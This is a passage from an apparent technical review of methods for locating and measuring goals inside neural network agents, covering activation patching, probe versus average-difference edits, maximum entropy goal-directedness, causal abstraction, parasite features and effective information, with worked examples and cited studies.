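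Changing the weights worked better. The study trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as killing cows or making torches, while penalising large changes to the weights. It then transplanted only the most-changed weights into the original agent, and between 500 and 50,000 of the five million were enough for the agent to earn as much of the new reward as the retrained copy. Retraining with other random seeds changed many of the same weights, so the choice of weights was not arbitrary. With two transplants at once, the agent mostly pursued both goals. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* also traces goal-directed behaviour to a small share of an agent's weights, though it looked for weights that preserve existing behaviour.

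These transplants control which reward the agent pursues, but they don't reveal a variable that one could set to any goal. Each new goal needed its own training run. The post interprets the weights as reflexes tied to particular goals, such as a stronger tendency to mine coal when coal is nearby, and reports no sign of long-term planning that one could redirect. Retraining may also have added these tendencies to an agent that originally had no such goals.

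Other small agents do store their choice of target in their activations. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes a maze agent whose activation patterns for different objects differed almost only in magnitude. Adding a constant to the activations sent the agent to a different object.

### Four explanations and how to separate them

If a probe does no better than one trained on the raw observation, there may be no goal representation to edit. If the probe does better but edits along its direction still fail, there are at least four possible explanations. For each, the table lists an experimental result that would favour it over the others.

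| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Correlated directions: the probe relies partly on activations that vary with the goal but don't control behaviour | Patching the whole activation vector at the same layer and tokens redirects the agent |
| Wrong layer: the network has already used the information, or doesn't use it yet | Patching the whole vector at the same tokens works at some other single layer |
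| Redundant copies: other tokens or channels hold the same information | Editing one copy fails at every layer, but editing several copies together at one layer works |
| Later recomputation: the network works out the goal again after the edit | Probes on later layers read the new goal at first and then the old one, and the edit works if those layers can no longer reach the source |

Correlated directions are a problem because a probe's weights describe how to read a property from the activations, not how the activations change when that property changes. Suppose one activation holds a goal signal plus noise, *g* + *n*, and another holds the same noise, *n*. The best probe subtracts the second from the first and recovers *g* exactly. But when the goal changes, only the first activation changes on average. An edit along the probe's weights raises the first but also lowers the second, which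 disturbs anything the network computes from the second.

The average difference in activations avoids this problem, and it worked much better than probe directions in a network studied in *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026). The network predicts a taxi's next turn in Manhattan from its origin, destination and turns so far. At layer 18, a linear probe identified the current intersection 98.1% of the time, and a method based on average activations did so 99.7% of the time. The gap was far larger for editing. The researchers changed the taxi's represented position to another intersection next to the destination and checked whether the network chose the right turn from there. Edits using average differences succeeded in 93.0% of cases, and edits using probe directions succeeded in at most 59.0%. The two edits were scaled differently, which may account for part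 of the gap.

Beckmann and colleagues also used average differences to find a representation of the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they set this representation to a chosen direction, the taxi followed that direction over 12 moves with a median deviation of 18.1 degrees. Removing the representation left the moves legal but severely impaired the network's ability to reach distant destinations. Researchers could therefore both read and edit at least this goal representation.

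Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truthfulness probe on the language model Gemma 2 9B. Of the 100 sparse autoencoder features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 with the largest gradient-estimated effect on the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1% for random features. The difference was smaller (12.2% against 8.5%) when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other.

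The best layer for reading is often not the best one for editing. Beckmann and colleagues read the taxi's position best at layer 18 but edited it best at layer 11. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports a starker mismatch in an image model that counts objects. In the last layers, probes on the tokens of individual objects recovered the total count more than 90% of the time, but patching those tokens had no effect. The probes did much worse in the middle layers, yet patching the same tokens there could change the model's answer.

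A goal can survive an edit because other copies of it remain or because later layers recompute it. These explanations are hard to tell apart, since the original goal survives in both cases. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that changing sparse autoencoder features at one layer of a language model did not change any output. The paper suggests both that later layers compensate and that several layers hold the same information, and the null result is consistent with either explanation.

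In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate the emotions in a story. Steering along a probe's weights did not work at a single layer but did work at seven. They favour recomputation as the explanation, meaning that later layers work out the emotion again from the story and so correct for an edit at one layer. But steering along average differences worked at a single layer, and recomputation should have undone that edit too. Correlated directions may therefore be part of the explanation. Seven edits can also add up to a stronger push than one, so establishing recomputation would require edits of equal total strength and probes on the later layers.

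All these comparisons require an editing method that works. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an attempt to steer a language model's final answer along the gradient of a probe. The method failed a check the researchers had set in advance, so they called the result uninterpretable and drew no conclusion about whether the model uses what the probe reads. A null result is more informative if the same procedure has already changed something else in the same network.

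For GPT-OSS-20B, correlated directions can't explain the failed patches, because each patch replaced the whole activation vector at the chosen tokens. The other three explanations remain open. Arghal and colleagues tested only three of the model's 24 layers and patched one group of tokens at a time. A follow-up experiment could patch the grid, the end of the prompt and the written reasoning together at a single layer, then leave each group unpatched in turn to see which can preserve the original move. Decoding the map again a few layers later would show whether the old goal returns.

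## Choosing the variables for a goal-directedness measure

Probes and edits test whether a particular record matters to a policy. They don't give a number for how goal-directed the policy is, or for how much a single neuron or feature contributes. Researchers have proposed several such numbers, but each depends on prior choices, such as what counts as the decision, which outcomes could be its target and how finely to describe both. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) still treats precise definitions of an AI system's goals and beliefs as work to be done.

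### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this view into a formula. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better than chance we can predict a variable by assuming it optimises a given utility function.

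The calculation starts from a causal model, a graph whose arrows run from causes to their effects. In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The cheese's position affects which way the mouse moves, and the position and movement together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. The researcher then picks a candidate decision variable, here the movement, and a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

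The utility function doesn't settle how competent the mouse is. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility that some policy could attain, and for each one they take the most random policy that attains it (the one with maximum entropy). This avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. For a single decision *d* in situation *s*, these policies have the form

$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]\big)}{\sum_{d'}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',s]\big)}$$

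When β is zero the choice is random, when β is large it is nearly always the best one, and when β is negative the policy tends to avoid utility. The last step is to find the policy in this set, Π<sub>U</sub>, that best predicts the real policy π, and to subtract what random guessing would have achieved:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_D\Big(\log\pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\tfrac{1}{|D|}\Big)\Big]$$

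The sum runs over the decisions, Pa<sub>D</sub> stands for the variables a decision *D* can respond to, and |*D*| is the number of values *D* can take. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The best prediction also gives this move a probability of 0.8, which requires β = ln 2. Its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, while that of a random guess is ln ½ = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, β grows without limit, the prediction becomes perfect, and the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats.

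MEG is never negative and never exceeds the sum of ln |*D*| over all decisions. A random policy scores zero, and a policy that always makes the uniquely best choice reaches the maximum. The score is also zero if the decision has no causal influence on the utility. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because halving β gives the same predictions.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as predictable from the utility function. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when a policy does worse than chance. Without this correction, the score would not distinguish an agent that collects coins from one that dodges them.

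### Decisions, observations and targets

Leaving a variable out of the model can give a fully goal-directed mouse a low score. The mouse that scored 0.19 could see where the cheese was and still went the wrong way a fifth of the time. Suppose instead that the mouse can only smell the cheese, that the smell comes from the wrong side a fifth of the time, and that the mouse always follows it. If we record only the cheese's position and the mouse's movement, the statistics are the same and the score is still 0.19. If the model also includes the smell as the thing the mouse responds to, following it is the single best choice and the score is 0.69.

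The choice of target variables matters just as much. When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues choose a set of target variables and take the highest score that any utility function of those variables achieves. If the target is the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. If the target leaves out what the agent pursues, the score will be misleadingly low.

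In Mini and colleagues' test of the maze network, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time when it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. As a rough calculation, if we treat reaching or missing the cheese as a single two-way decision, a utility function for cheese alone scores about 0.09 out of 0.69. A function that also depended on the distance from the cheese to the corner would score higher, because that distance predicts the agent's choice.

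Nearer targets also tend to score higher. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision can affect an outcome only through some intermediate variable, the intermediate variable scores at least as high as the outcome. An agent that steers towards a result next week must therefore also appear to steer towards something tomorrow. This helps detect goal-directedness early, but the target with the highest score may not be the agent's final goal.

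Their experiments used CliffWorld, a 4×10 grid with a goal region, a cliff to avoid and wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards the cliff. As they widened the goal region from one square to four, the optimal policy's goal-directedness score with respect to the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, with a low of 16.8 at three squares. Many policies do well when the goal is large, so success is weaker evidence of optimisation. When they used a small neural network to search for the best utility function, the score stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The policy always headed for the nearest part of the region, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did.

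The search behind this result guarantees only a lower bound. For the one-square goal it found 34.3, less than the 37.8 that the true reward alone achieves. The method also requires running other policies in the environment, so recordings of the agent are not enough.

### The same measure inside a network

MacDermott and colleagues applied MEG to behaviour, but they hope to extend it to interpretability by using utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input. One can also treat a neuron or a feature as the decision variable. MEG then measures how well one can predict its activation by supposing that the activation is chosen to obtain the cheese.

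The following constructed example shows what happens. The cheese is on side *c* and a wall cue has the value *w*. Both are +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other. The network has two neurons,

$$n_1=c+w,\qquad n_2=c-w$$

and moves to the side given by the sign of *n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub>, choosing at random if the sum is zero. The utility is +1 for the cheese's side and −1 for the other. Since the sum is always 2*c*, the wall cue cancels out and the agent always gets the cheese.

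The network represents *c* as a feature, the average of the two neurons. This feature has two values, only one of which leads to the cheese. As a decision variable, it scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the maximum for a two-valued variable.

Neuron *n*<sub>1</sub> can be −2, 0 or 2. Scoring it means holding *n*<sub>2</sub> fixed and finding which values of *n*<sub>1</sub> would have led to the cheese. Because the agent always succeeds, the best prediction gives those values equal probability. The gain in each case is therefore ln 3 minus the natural logarithm of the number of those values.

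| *c*, *w* | *n*<sub>1</sub>, *n*<sub>2</sub> | Move | Values of *n*<sub>1</sub> that lead to the cheese | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 2, 0 | +1 | 2 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| +1, −1 | 0, 2 | +1 | 0 or 2 | ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.41 |
| −1, +1 | 0, −2 | −1 | 0 or −2 | ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.41 |
| −1, −1 | −2, 0 | −1 | −2 | ln 3 = 1.10 |

The average is ln 3 − 0.5 ln 2 = 0.75, which is 68% of the neuron's maximum of 1.10. The neuron's raw score is higher than the feature's, but it is a smaller share of the maximum. Neither comparison is reliable, because the two variables have different numbers of values, and a variable with more values has more room to do better than chance.

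The same calculation works for the other units and for pairs of them.

| Decision variable | Number of values | MEG | Maximum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature *c* | 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 100% |
| Feature *w* | 2 | 0 | 0.69 | 0% |
| Neuron *n*<sub>1</sub> | 3 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 68% |
| Neuron *n*<sub>2</sub> | 3 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 68% |
| Both features together | 4 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 50% |
| Both neurons together | 9 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 50% |

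The first four rows show an advantage of features over neurons. The features' scores distinguish the variable that obtains the cheese from the one that does nothing, while the neurons' scores are equal and don't show this difference. The comparison is fair because the two features have the same number of values.

The last two rows are more worrying. The two features and the two neurons carry the same information, since either pair can be computed from the other, yet the neurons score 1.10 and the features 0.69. The scores differ because the neurons' score counts nine combinations of values, five of which, such as both being 2, never occur in this network. If we count only the four that occur, the neurons also score 0.69. The list of allowed values is therefore another choice that affects the result.

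Dividing by the maximum doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose we record the strength of feature *c* as well as its sign, using four grades for each sign, and only the sign affects the move. Four of the eight values then lead to the cheese, so the raw score is still ln 2, but its share of the maximum drops from 100% to 33%. Activations in real networks are practically continuous, but MEG requires a finite number of values, so someone always has to choose the number of grades. A fairer test would compare a feature with random directions from the same layer, divided into the same number of grades.

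Scoring a unit this way also requires interventions, because the score depends on what the agent would have done if the unit had taken another value. This is an advantage over probes, because a channel that varies with the goal but doesn't affect the action scores zero.

Redundancy is still a problem. Suppose a network stores three copies of *c* and follows the majority. Changing one copy never changes the move, so each copy scores zero, although the three together score ln 2. Scores for single cheese-tracking channels in the maze network might therefore greatly understate the group's effect.

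### A classifier that needs no named target

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) ask whether a policy is likely to have come from optimising some reward function, without naming a target. They compare three ways of producing policies. The first picks a policy uniformly at random. The second gives every state or transition a random reward and picks a policy that is near-optimal for those rewards. The third does the same but rewards only a few states or transitions, which should favour policies that look further ahead.

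Their measure is the ratio of how likely a policy π<sub>0</sub> is under a more goal-directed method *A* and a less goal-directed method *B*:

$$G(\pi_0)=\frac{P(\pi_0\mid A)}{P(\pi_0\mid B)}=\frac{P(A\mid\pi_0)}{1-P(A\mid\pi_0)}$$

For example, an environment with 10 states and 4 actions has about a million deterministic policies. If optimising random rewards produces a certain policy once in 10,000 draws, its ratio is about 100. Counting such draws is infeasible in a large environment, but the second form of the ratio, which follows from Bayes' rule if both methods are equally common, lets us estimate it with a classifier trained to tell which method produced a policy. An output of 0.8 gives a ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4.

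In small random environments, the classifier could distinguish optimised policies from random ones. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which optimised policies did less often. But classifiers given the same inputs could not reliably distinguish policies optimised for sparse rewards from those optimised for dense ones.

Xu and Rivera used that second comparison for language models. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on a set of mathematics problems, computing the loss either on every token of a text (dense) or on one random token (sparse). They trained a classifier to distinguish the two models by their activations and tested it on models fine-tuned on another set of mathematics problems. It ranked the one-token models as the sparsest, followed by models trained on ten tokens and then the dense ones. It also labelled a model trained by direct preference optimisation,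 which learns from comparisons between whole answers, as sparse with about 66% accuracy.

The classifier detects something that carries over between datasets, but there is good reason to doubt that it is goal-directedness. Computing the loss on one random token doesn't change which policies are best, the way a sparse reward function does, because on average that loss equals the loss over all tokens. Both models are therefore learning the same objective, one of them from a much noisier signal. The classifier may be detecting how noisy the fine-tuning was, or how far it had progressed.

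Training can leave traces of this general kind. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 models (1 to 32 billion parameters), each fine-tuned on a narrow subject, with their original versions. The differences in their activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text were enough to reveal the subject. A classifier can therefore learn a great deal about a model's training from activations unrelated to pursuing a goal. The paper doesn't directly explain Xu and Rivera's result, because it concerns the content of the training data rather than the density of the loss.

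A simple control would be to fine-tune a model with the dense loss on far fewer examples, or with noise added to its updates. If the classifier labeled that model sparse, it would be detecting noise.

Xu and Rivera acknowledge that their classifiers may be overfitting to the fine-tuning process, and that they have no ground truth to check the classifiers against. In one test, they used a simulated taxi game with 500 states and changed 70 to 80 of a trained policy's actions so that the policy got stuck in loops. The classifiers still rated these policies about as goal-directed as the originals. Xu and Rivera conclude that the classifiers were probably measuring something else, such as how often a policy stays where it is.

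The choice of variables affects this measure too. Whether a reward function is sparse depends on how the environment is described. A reward for having cheese in view involves one feature but perhaps thousands of individual states. Xu and Rivera say it would be more realistic to define rewards over concepts than over states, which again raises the question of which concepts to use.

### The case against an objective measure

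*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Rajcic and Søgaard, argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. On this view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that different networks can realise the same goal, and they also give several cases in which a definition like MEG seems to fail.

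In one case, the grid has no cheese, so wandering is as good a way to pursue cheese as any other. In another, a stone replaces the mouse, and its behaviour is trivially optimal because it can't move. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

MEG handles these cases better than its informal definition suggests. It measures improvement over random guessing, so the score is zero if every option gives the same utility or only one option exists. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may deal with the stone, but correctly object that the score for the black hole still depends on how one sets up the model. The score is zero if utility depends only on where the mouse ends up, but it can be positive if utility also depends on the route.

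*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder case for MEG, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. If its goal is taken to be a room at 20 degrees, and no other setting brings the room there, MEG gives it the maximum score. But the thermostat would do the same if 20 degrees were useless, so most people would say it has no goal. The maze network trained with the cheese always in the corner raises the same doubt. Dealing with such cases requires changing what the actions lead to and seeing whether the system adapts. MacDermott and colleagues leave this extension of MEG to future work.

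### Separating goals from capabilities

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that a measure may confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. The mouse with the unreliable nose is an example, and so is any language model that fails a task because the task is too hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address this by comparing an agent's performance with the best it could do with its own capabilities:

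$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{best, given capabilities}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

*R* is the total reward. The mouse that always follows its unreliable nose averages 0.6, which is the best possible result with that nose, while a random mouse averages 0. The mouse that follows its nose therefore scores 1, compared with 28% of the maximum under MEG when the model leaves out the smell.

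Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models available in early 2025. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, whose heights it could measure only with some error. To estimate its capability, they separately asked it to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would have built with errors of that size. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated ones 18 cm and the model's real ones 17 cm, the score would be 2/3.

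Most models did not fully use their capabilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Prompting the models to try hard helped, but they still did not use their capabilities fully. The models ranked similarly across the tasks, which suggests that the goal-directedness score reflects something fairly stable about each model. The score also differed from performance. In a task that involved planning and then building, no model performed perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they did about as well as their separate skills allowed.

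The method replaces one choice of variables with another, because someone has to list the relevant capabilities and find a subtask for each. Everitt and colleagues also assume that a model tries harder on a short subtask than on a long task. They point out that a model may appear fully goal-directed under one breakdown of a task but not under another. For the stone, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the measure is undefined.

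The measure also applies only to the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be effectively pursuing something else, such as finishing quickly, if its training rewarded that. This makes the measure less useful for finding goals that nobody specified, and finding those goals is the main reason to look inside a policy.

Comparing a model's moves with the map decoded from its activations has a similar purpose, but it adjusts for the model's beliefs about the grid rather than its skills.

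### The granularity problem

The most serious objection is that one can always describe a goal in more or less detail. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, whether it wants it now or later, and whether it wants cheese or only relief from hunger. One can always add a statement to the description of a goal and get a narrower goal that fits the same behaviour. They see no general way to tell whether an agent is pursuing the broader goal or the narrower one.

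A defender of MEG can reply that experiments can address some of these questions. In another constructed example, the mouse has only ever met cheddar. A utility function that rewards any cheese and one that rewards only cheddar both score 0.69. The experimenter then replaces the cheddar with brie in half of the trials.

| Utility function | Mouse goes to both cheeses | Mouse goes to cheddar and ignores brie |
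|---|---|---|
| Any cheese | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Cheddar only | 0.35 | 0.35 |

If the mouse always goes to the brie as well, the cheddar function predicts only half of the trials and its score is halved. If the mouse moves at random when there is brie, it goes to the cheese in 75% of all trials. The function for any cheese then predicts too high a rate in one half of the trials and too low a rate in the other, and scores only 0.13. In both cases the better description scores higher. Langosco and colleagues' test with the yellow gem and the red line worked in much the same way.

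Each such experiment settles one distinction, and one can always draw more. Arghal and colleagues note that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the experimenter can design its environments, but only under strong assumptions, such as that the agent is optimal and generalises perfectly. They doubt that language-model agents meet these assumptions. They also cite a proof that behaviour provides strictly limited information about an agent's goals when its internal model differs from its real environment. So the reply reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a description that scores higher than another in the situations tested may score lower in a new one.

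Looking inside the network doesn't solve the problem either. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. A researcher examining its activations would find a feature for yellow and might conclude that cheese was never the goal. Whether that is right depends on whether we define the goal by what the mouse represents or by what training selected it to find. Measurement can't settle this, because it is a disagreement about what the word "goal" means.

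A second reply is that the score is relative but not arbitrary. Abel and colleagues argue that any measurement of agency needs a reference frame, which includes the boundary of the agent, the causal variables and a rule for what counts as a meaningful goal, such as maximum entropy. Speed also depends on a reference frame, yet two people who agree on the frame will measure the same speed. MacDermott and colleagues take a similar position. They describe MEG as measuring the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and say that a system may be goal-directed even if those variables provide no evidence of it.

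Rajcic and Søgaard are closer to the other side than their paper's title suggests, since they do not call the measures misguided. They are open to using them as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. For a neural network, this means reporting the score along with the units, the number of values each unit can take and the situations tested.

The remaining disagreement is over whether some frames are better than others. Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, but suggest that one could choose by predictive or explanatory power. In the constructed network, this criterion would favour the features over the neurons, because a single two-valued variable predicts every move. We can't use MEG to make this choice because its scores change with the grain, so we need separate tests such as effective information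 and causal abstraction.

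## Testing whether features are the right grain

A good description of a network is simpler than the full list of its activations but still predicts what happens when someone changes part of the network. Many descriptions fit the runs a researcher has already recorded, so predicting the effects of changes is a harder test. Two theories formalize this idea. Causal abstraction concerns whether a simpler model correctly predicts the effects of changes, while causal emergence concerns how tightly causes and effects determine each other at different levels of detail.

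### Swapping a target between two mazes

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) compares a network with a short algorithm that has named variables, such as "target location". The researcher assigns a group of units to each variable and decides which activations represent each value. Any such assignment combines three operations: ignoring some units, merging several units into one variable, and merging values that have the same effect. The paper illustrates the last operation with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that pecks at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, calling crimson the cause is too specific, because the bird would have pecked at a scarlet one too.

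The test is activation patching with a prediction attached. The researcher copies the chosen units' values from a source input into the run on a base input, makes the same swap in the algorithm and checks whether the two outputs agree. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which they do:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{network}(b_k;\,U\leftarrow s_k)=\text{algorithm}(b_k;\,T\leftarrow s_k)\,\big]$$

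Here *b<sub>k</sub>* and *s<sub>k</sub>* are the base and source inputs of pair *k*, *U* is the group of units, and *T* is the variable *U* is supposed to represent.

In the maze network, *T* would be the location of the cheese, and the move would depend on *T* and the walls. Suppose the cheese is on the left in the base maze and on the right in the source maze, which also has different walls. If the candidate channels encode *T*, copying them from the source run into the base run should make the agent act as if it were in the base maze with the cheese on the right. The easiest way to find the predicted move is to build that maze and run the unmodified network on it. One can then check whether the agent makes the same move after the copy.

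The test should exclude pairs in which the predicted move is the one the agent would have made anyway, because a unit that does nothing would get credit for them. The walls should differ within each pair, because otherwise replacing the whole layer could score 100%. In their resampling test, Mini and colleagues recorded how often the move changed, not how often it changed to the predicted move, so their 40% is not an interchange accuracy.

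We can illustrate the measure with the two-neuron network from the MEG example, where *n*<sub>1</sub> = *c* + *w* and *n*<sub>2</sub> = *c* − *w*. Here *c* is the side of the cheese, *w* is the wall cue, and the agent follows the sign of *n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub>. The algorithm is "go to the side *T*", and the table covers all pairs in which the cheese is on different sides.

| Units swapped | IIA |
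|---|---|
| Feature *c* | 100% |
| Feature *w* | 0% |
| Neuron *n*<sub>1</sub> or *n*<sub>2</sub> alone | 50% |
| Both neurons, or both features | 100% |

A single neuron scores only 50% because the swap also brings in the source input's wall cue, which the other neuron no longer cancels. The two neurons together score the same as the two features together, which they don't under MEG. Interchange interventions use only values that the units take on real inputs, so nobody has to list the allowed values.

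Swapping a feature requires a change of coordinates. The researcher computes *c* and *w* from the neurons, replaces *c*, and converts back to neuron values. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes the search for sparse autoencoder features as a search for a causal abstraction of the network. Distributed alignment search instead trains a rotation of the layer so that swaps along the new axes have the predicted effects.

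Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe a case where this rotation was necessary in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. A small network had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. No assignment of neurons to variables reproduced this algorithm, but it did fit after a rotation. This is good evidence that directions are a better grain than neurons in that network, although the network had no convolutional channels to compare them with.

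### When the mapping is too flexible

A rotation is only one way to change coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any invertible mapping is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it, under fairly weak assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, every layer must preserve all information about the input, and for each possible output, every layer must have some activations that produce it. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm.

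The result holds because, if a layer's activations still identify the input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can compute from them the value that the algorithm's variable should have. It can then translate a swap of that variable into activations that produce the required output, so the mapping itself performs the computation that the researcher wanted to find in the network.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such mappings can also be learned. They used language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a task in which one person gives something to another and the model must name the recipient. The two smallest models never learned the task. Yet nonlinear mappings matched models of every size almost perfectly to an algorithm for the task, even when the models' weights were random. The largest model started to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer mapping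 reached near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at every stage of training. The IIA of linear mappings followed the model's performance much more closely.

Which units seem right therefore depends partly on which mappings the test allows. If the researcher allows no change of coordinates, variables must correspond to groups of neurons. Allowing rotations lets variables correspond to features, and allowing nonlinear mappings lets them correspond to almost anything. With a flexible enough mapping, a researcher might "find" a cheese location in a policy network that has never been trained. A sensible control is to repeat the search on a copy with random weights, as Jenner and colleagues did with their chess probe.

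Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and still count these matches as cases of a network implementing an algorithm, but they deny that every such match is a good explanation. Researchers usually want to know what a system will do on untried inputs or after more training, and a contrived mapping is unlikely to help with either. Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply. A nonlinear mapping they tested had low accuracy on sentences with names that were not in its training data.

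The reply also explains why a slightly less accurate description can be better. Suppose an agent mistakes a yellow pattern for cheese in one maze. An algorithm that includes this mistake as a rule will match the network more closely than one that only tracks the cheese. But only the simpler algorithm lets us say that the network got the location wrong. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that many accounts of representation require such errors to be possible.

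### Linear mappings can mislead too

Restricting the search to linear mappings, a common answer to the dilemma, doesn't resolve it. Suppose a researcher believes that the agent in the two-neuron network follows the wall cue, and describes the layer by *w* and *n*<sub>2</sub> instead of by *w* and *c*. This is a valid linear change of coordinates, because *c* = *n*<sub>2</sub> + *w*. Swapping in the source's wall cue *w*′ while holding *n*<sub>2</sub> fixed changes *c* to *c* − *w* + *w*′. Whenever the two wall cues differ, the agent now moves to the side of the source's cue. The IIA on those pairs is therefore 100%, even though the wall cue never affects the agent's moves in normal use.

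*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of result a parasite feature. It combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. The mistake is easy to catch here because the unmodified agent does not follow the wall cue, but it is harder to catch when the proposed algorithm gives the right answers.

The main example in *Parasite Features* is Llama 3.1 8B adding two-digit numbers. A plausible algorithm has a variable for whether to carry a one, and swapping that variable should change the answer by ten. The researchers could not find it with rotations alone, but they did with a rotation followed by a linear map of two dimensions. One direction in this space separated sums with a carry from those without, and a perpendicular direction moved the answer up or down by ten. Deleting both dimensions lowered accuracy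 only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them to add. The paper acknowledges that other components might have compensated for the loss.

The same paper proves that rotations can also produce parasite features, though under stricter conditions. A study of goals should therefore combine swaps with ablation. If swapping a supposed cheese feature redirects the agent, but the agent still pursues cheese after the feature is deleted, the feature may be a parasite, or the network may have another copy of the cheese's location.

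### Effective information

Causal abstraction starts from an algorithm that the researcher proposes. Causal emergence, which Erik Hoel and colleagues introduced in 2013, needs only a list of states and the probabilities of moving between them. Its original measure is effective information (EI). *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) defines it by forcing the system into each of its *n* states equally often and measuring how much information the resulting effects *E* carry about the forced states:

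$$\mathrm{EI}=H(E)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H\big(E\mid do(s_i)\big)$$

*H* is entropy in bits. The first term is large when the effects vary, and the second subtracts the noise in each effect.

Suppose a system has four states, where states 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 1, and state 4 leads to itself. If we force each state a quarter of the time, the next state is 1 in three quarters of cases and 4 in the rest. There is no noise, so EI is the entropy of that split, 0.81 bits. If we instead group states 1, 2 and 3 together and leave state 4 on its own, each group leads to itself, and forcing each group half the time gives an EI of 1 bit. The coarser description has more EI than the finer one, which is known in the theory as causal emergence.

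A coarser description can have higher EI because it averages out noise or merges states with the same effect. A neural network's forward pass is normally deterministic, so only merging can help, but a policy has many states to merge. Suppose the mouse stands at a junction, with three possible cheese squares down the left branch and one down the right. If the agent always goes to the cheese, the EI from the cheese's square to the next move is 0.81 bits, while the EI from its branch is 1 bit.

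This doesn't make "which branch" a better description of the goal than the location, which predicts the agent's moves from every position. Once the mouse has entered the left branch, the three squares there may require different moves, and the grouping no longer works. Grouping all of a layer's activations by the move they produce would give log<sub>2</sub> 5 = 2.32 bits for five moves, the most any description can reach, but it would only restate the policy's output. When calculated one step at a time, EI favours variables for the next action over variables for a target.

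### Does the gain come from the weighting?

In the four-state example, state 4 accounts for a quarter of the interventions in the fine description and half of them in the coarse one. If we keep the original weights, the groups occur three quarters and one quarter of the time, and the coarse description has 0.81 bits, the same as the fine one. In general, merging states can't increase the mutual information between causes and effects if the weights are fixed. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised this as a possible criticism of the theory.

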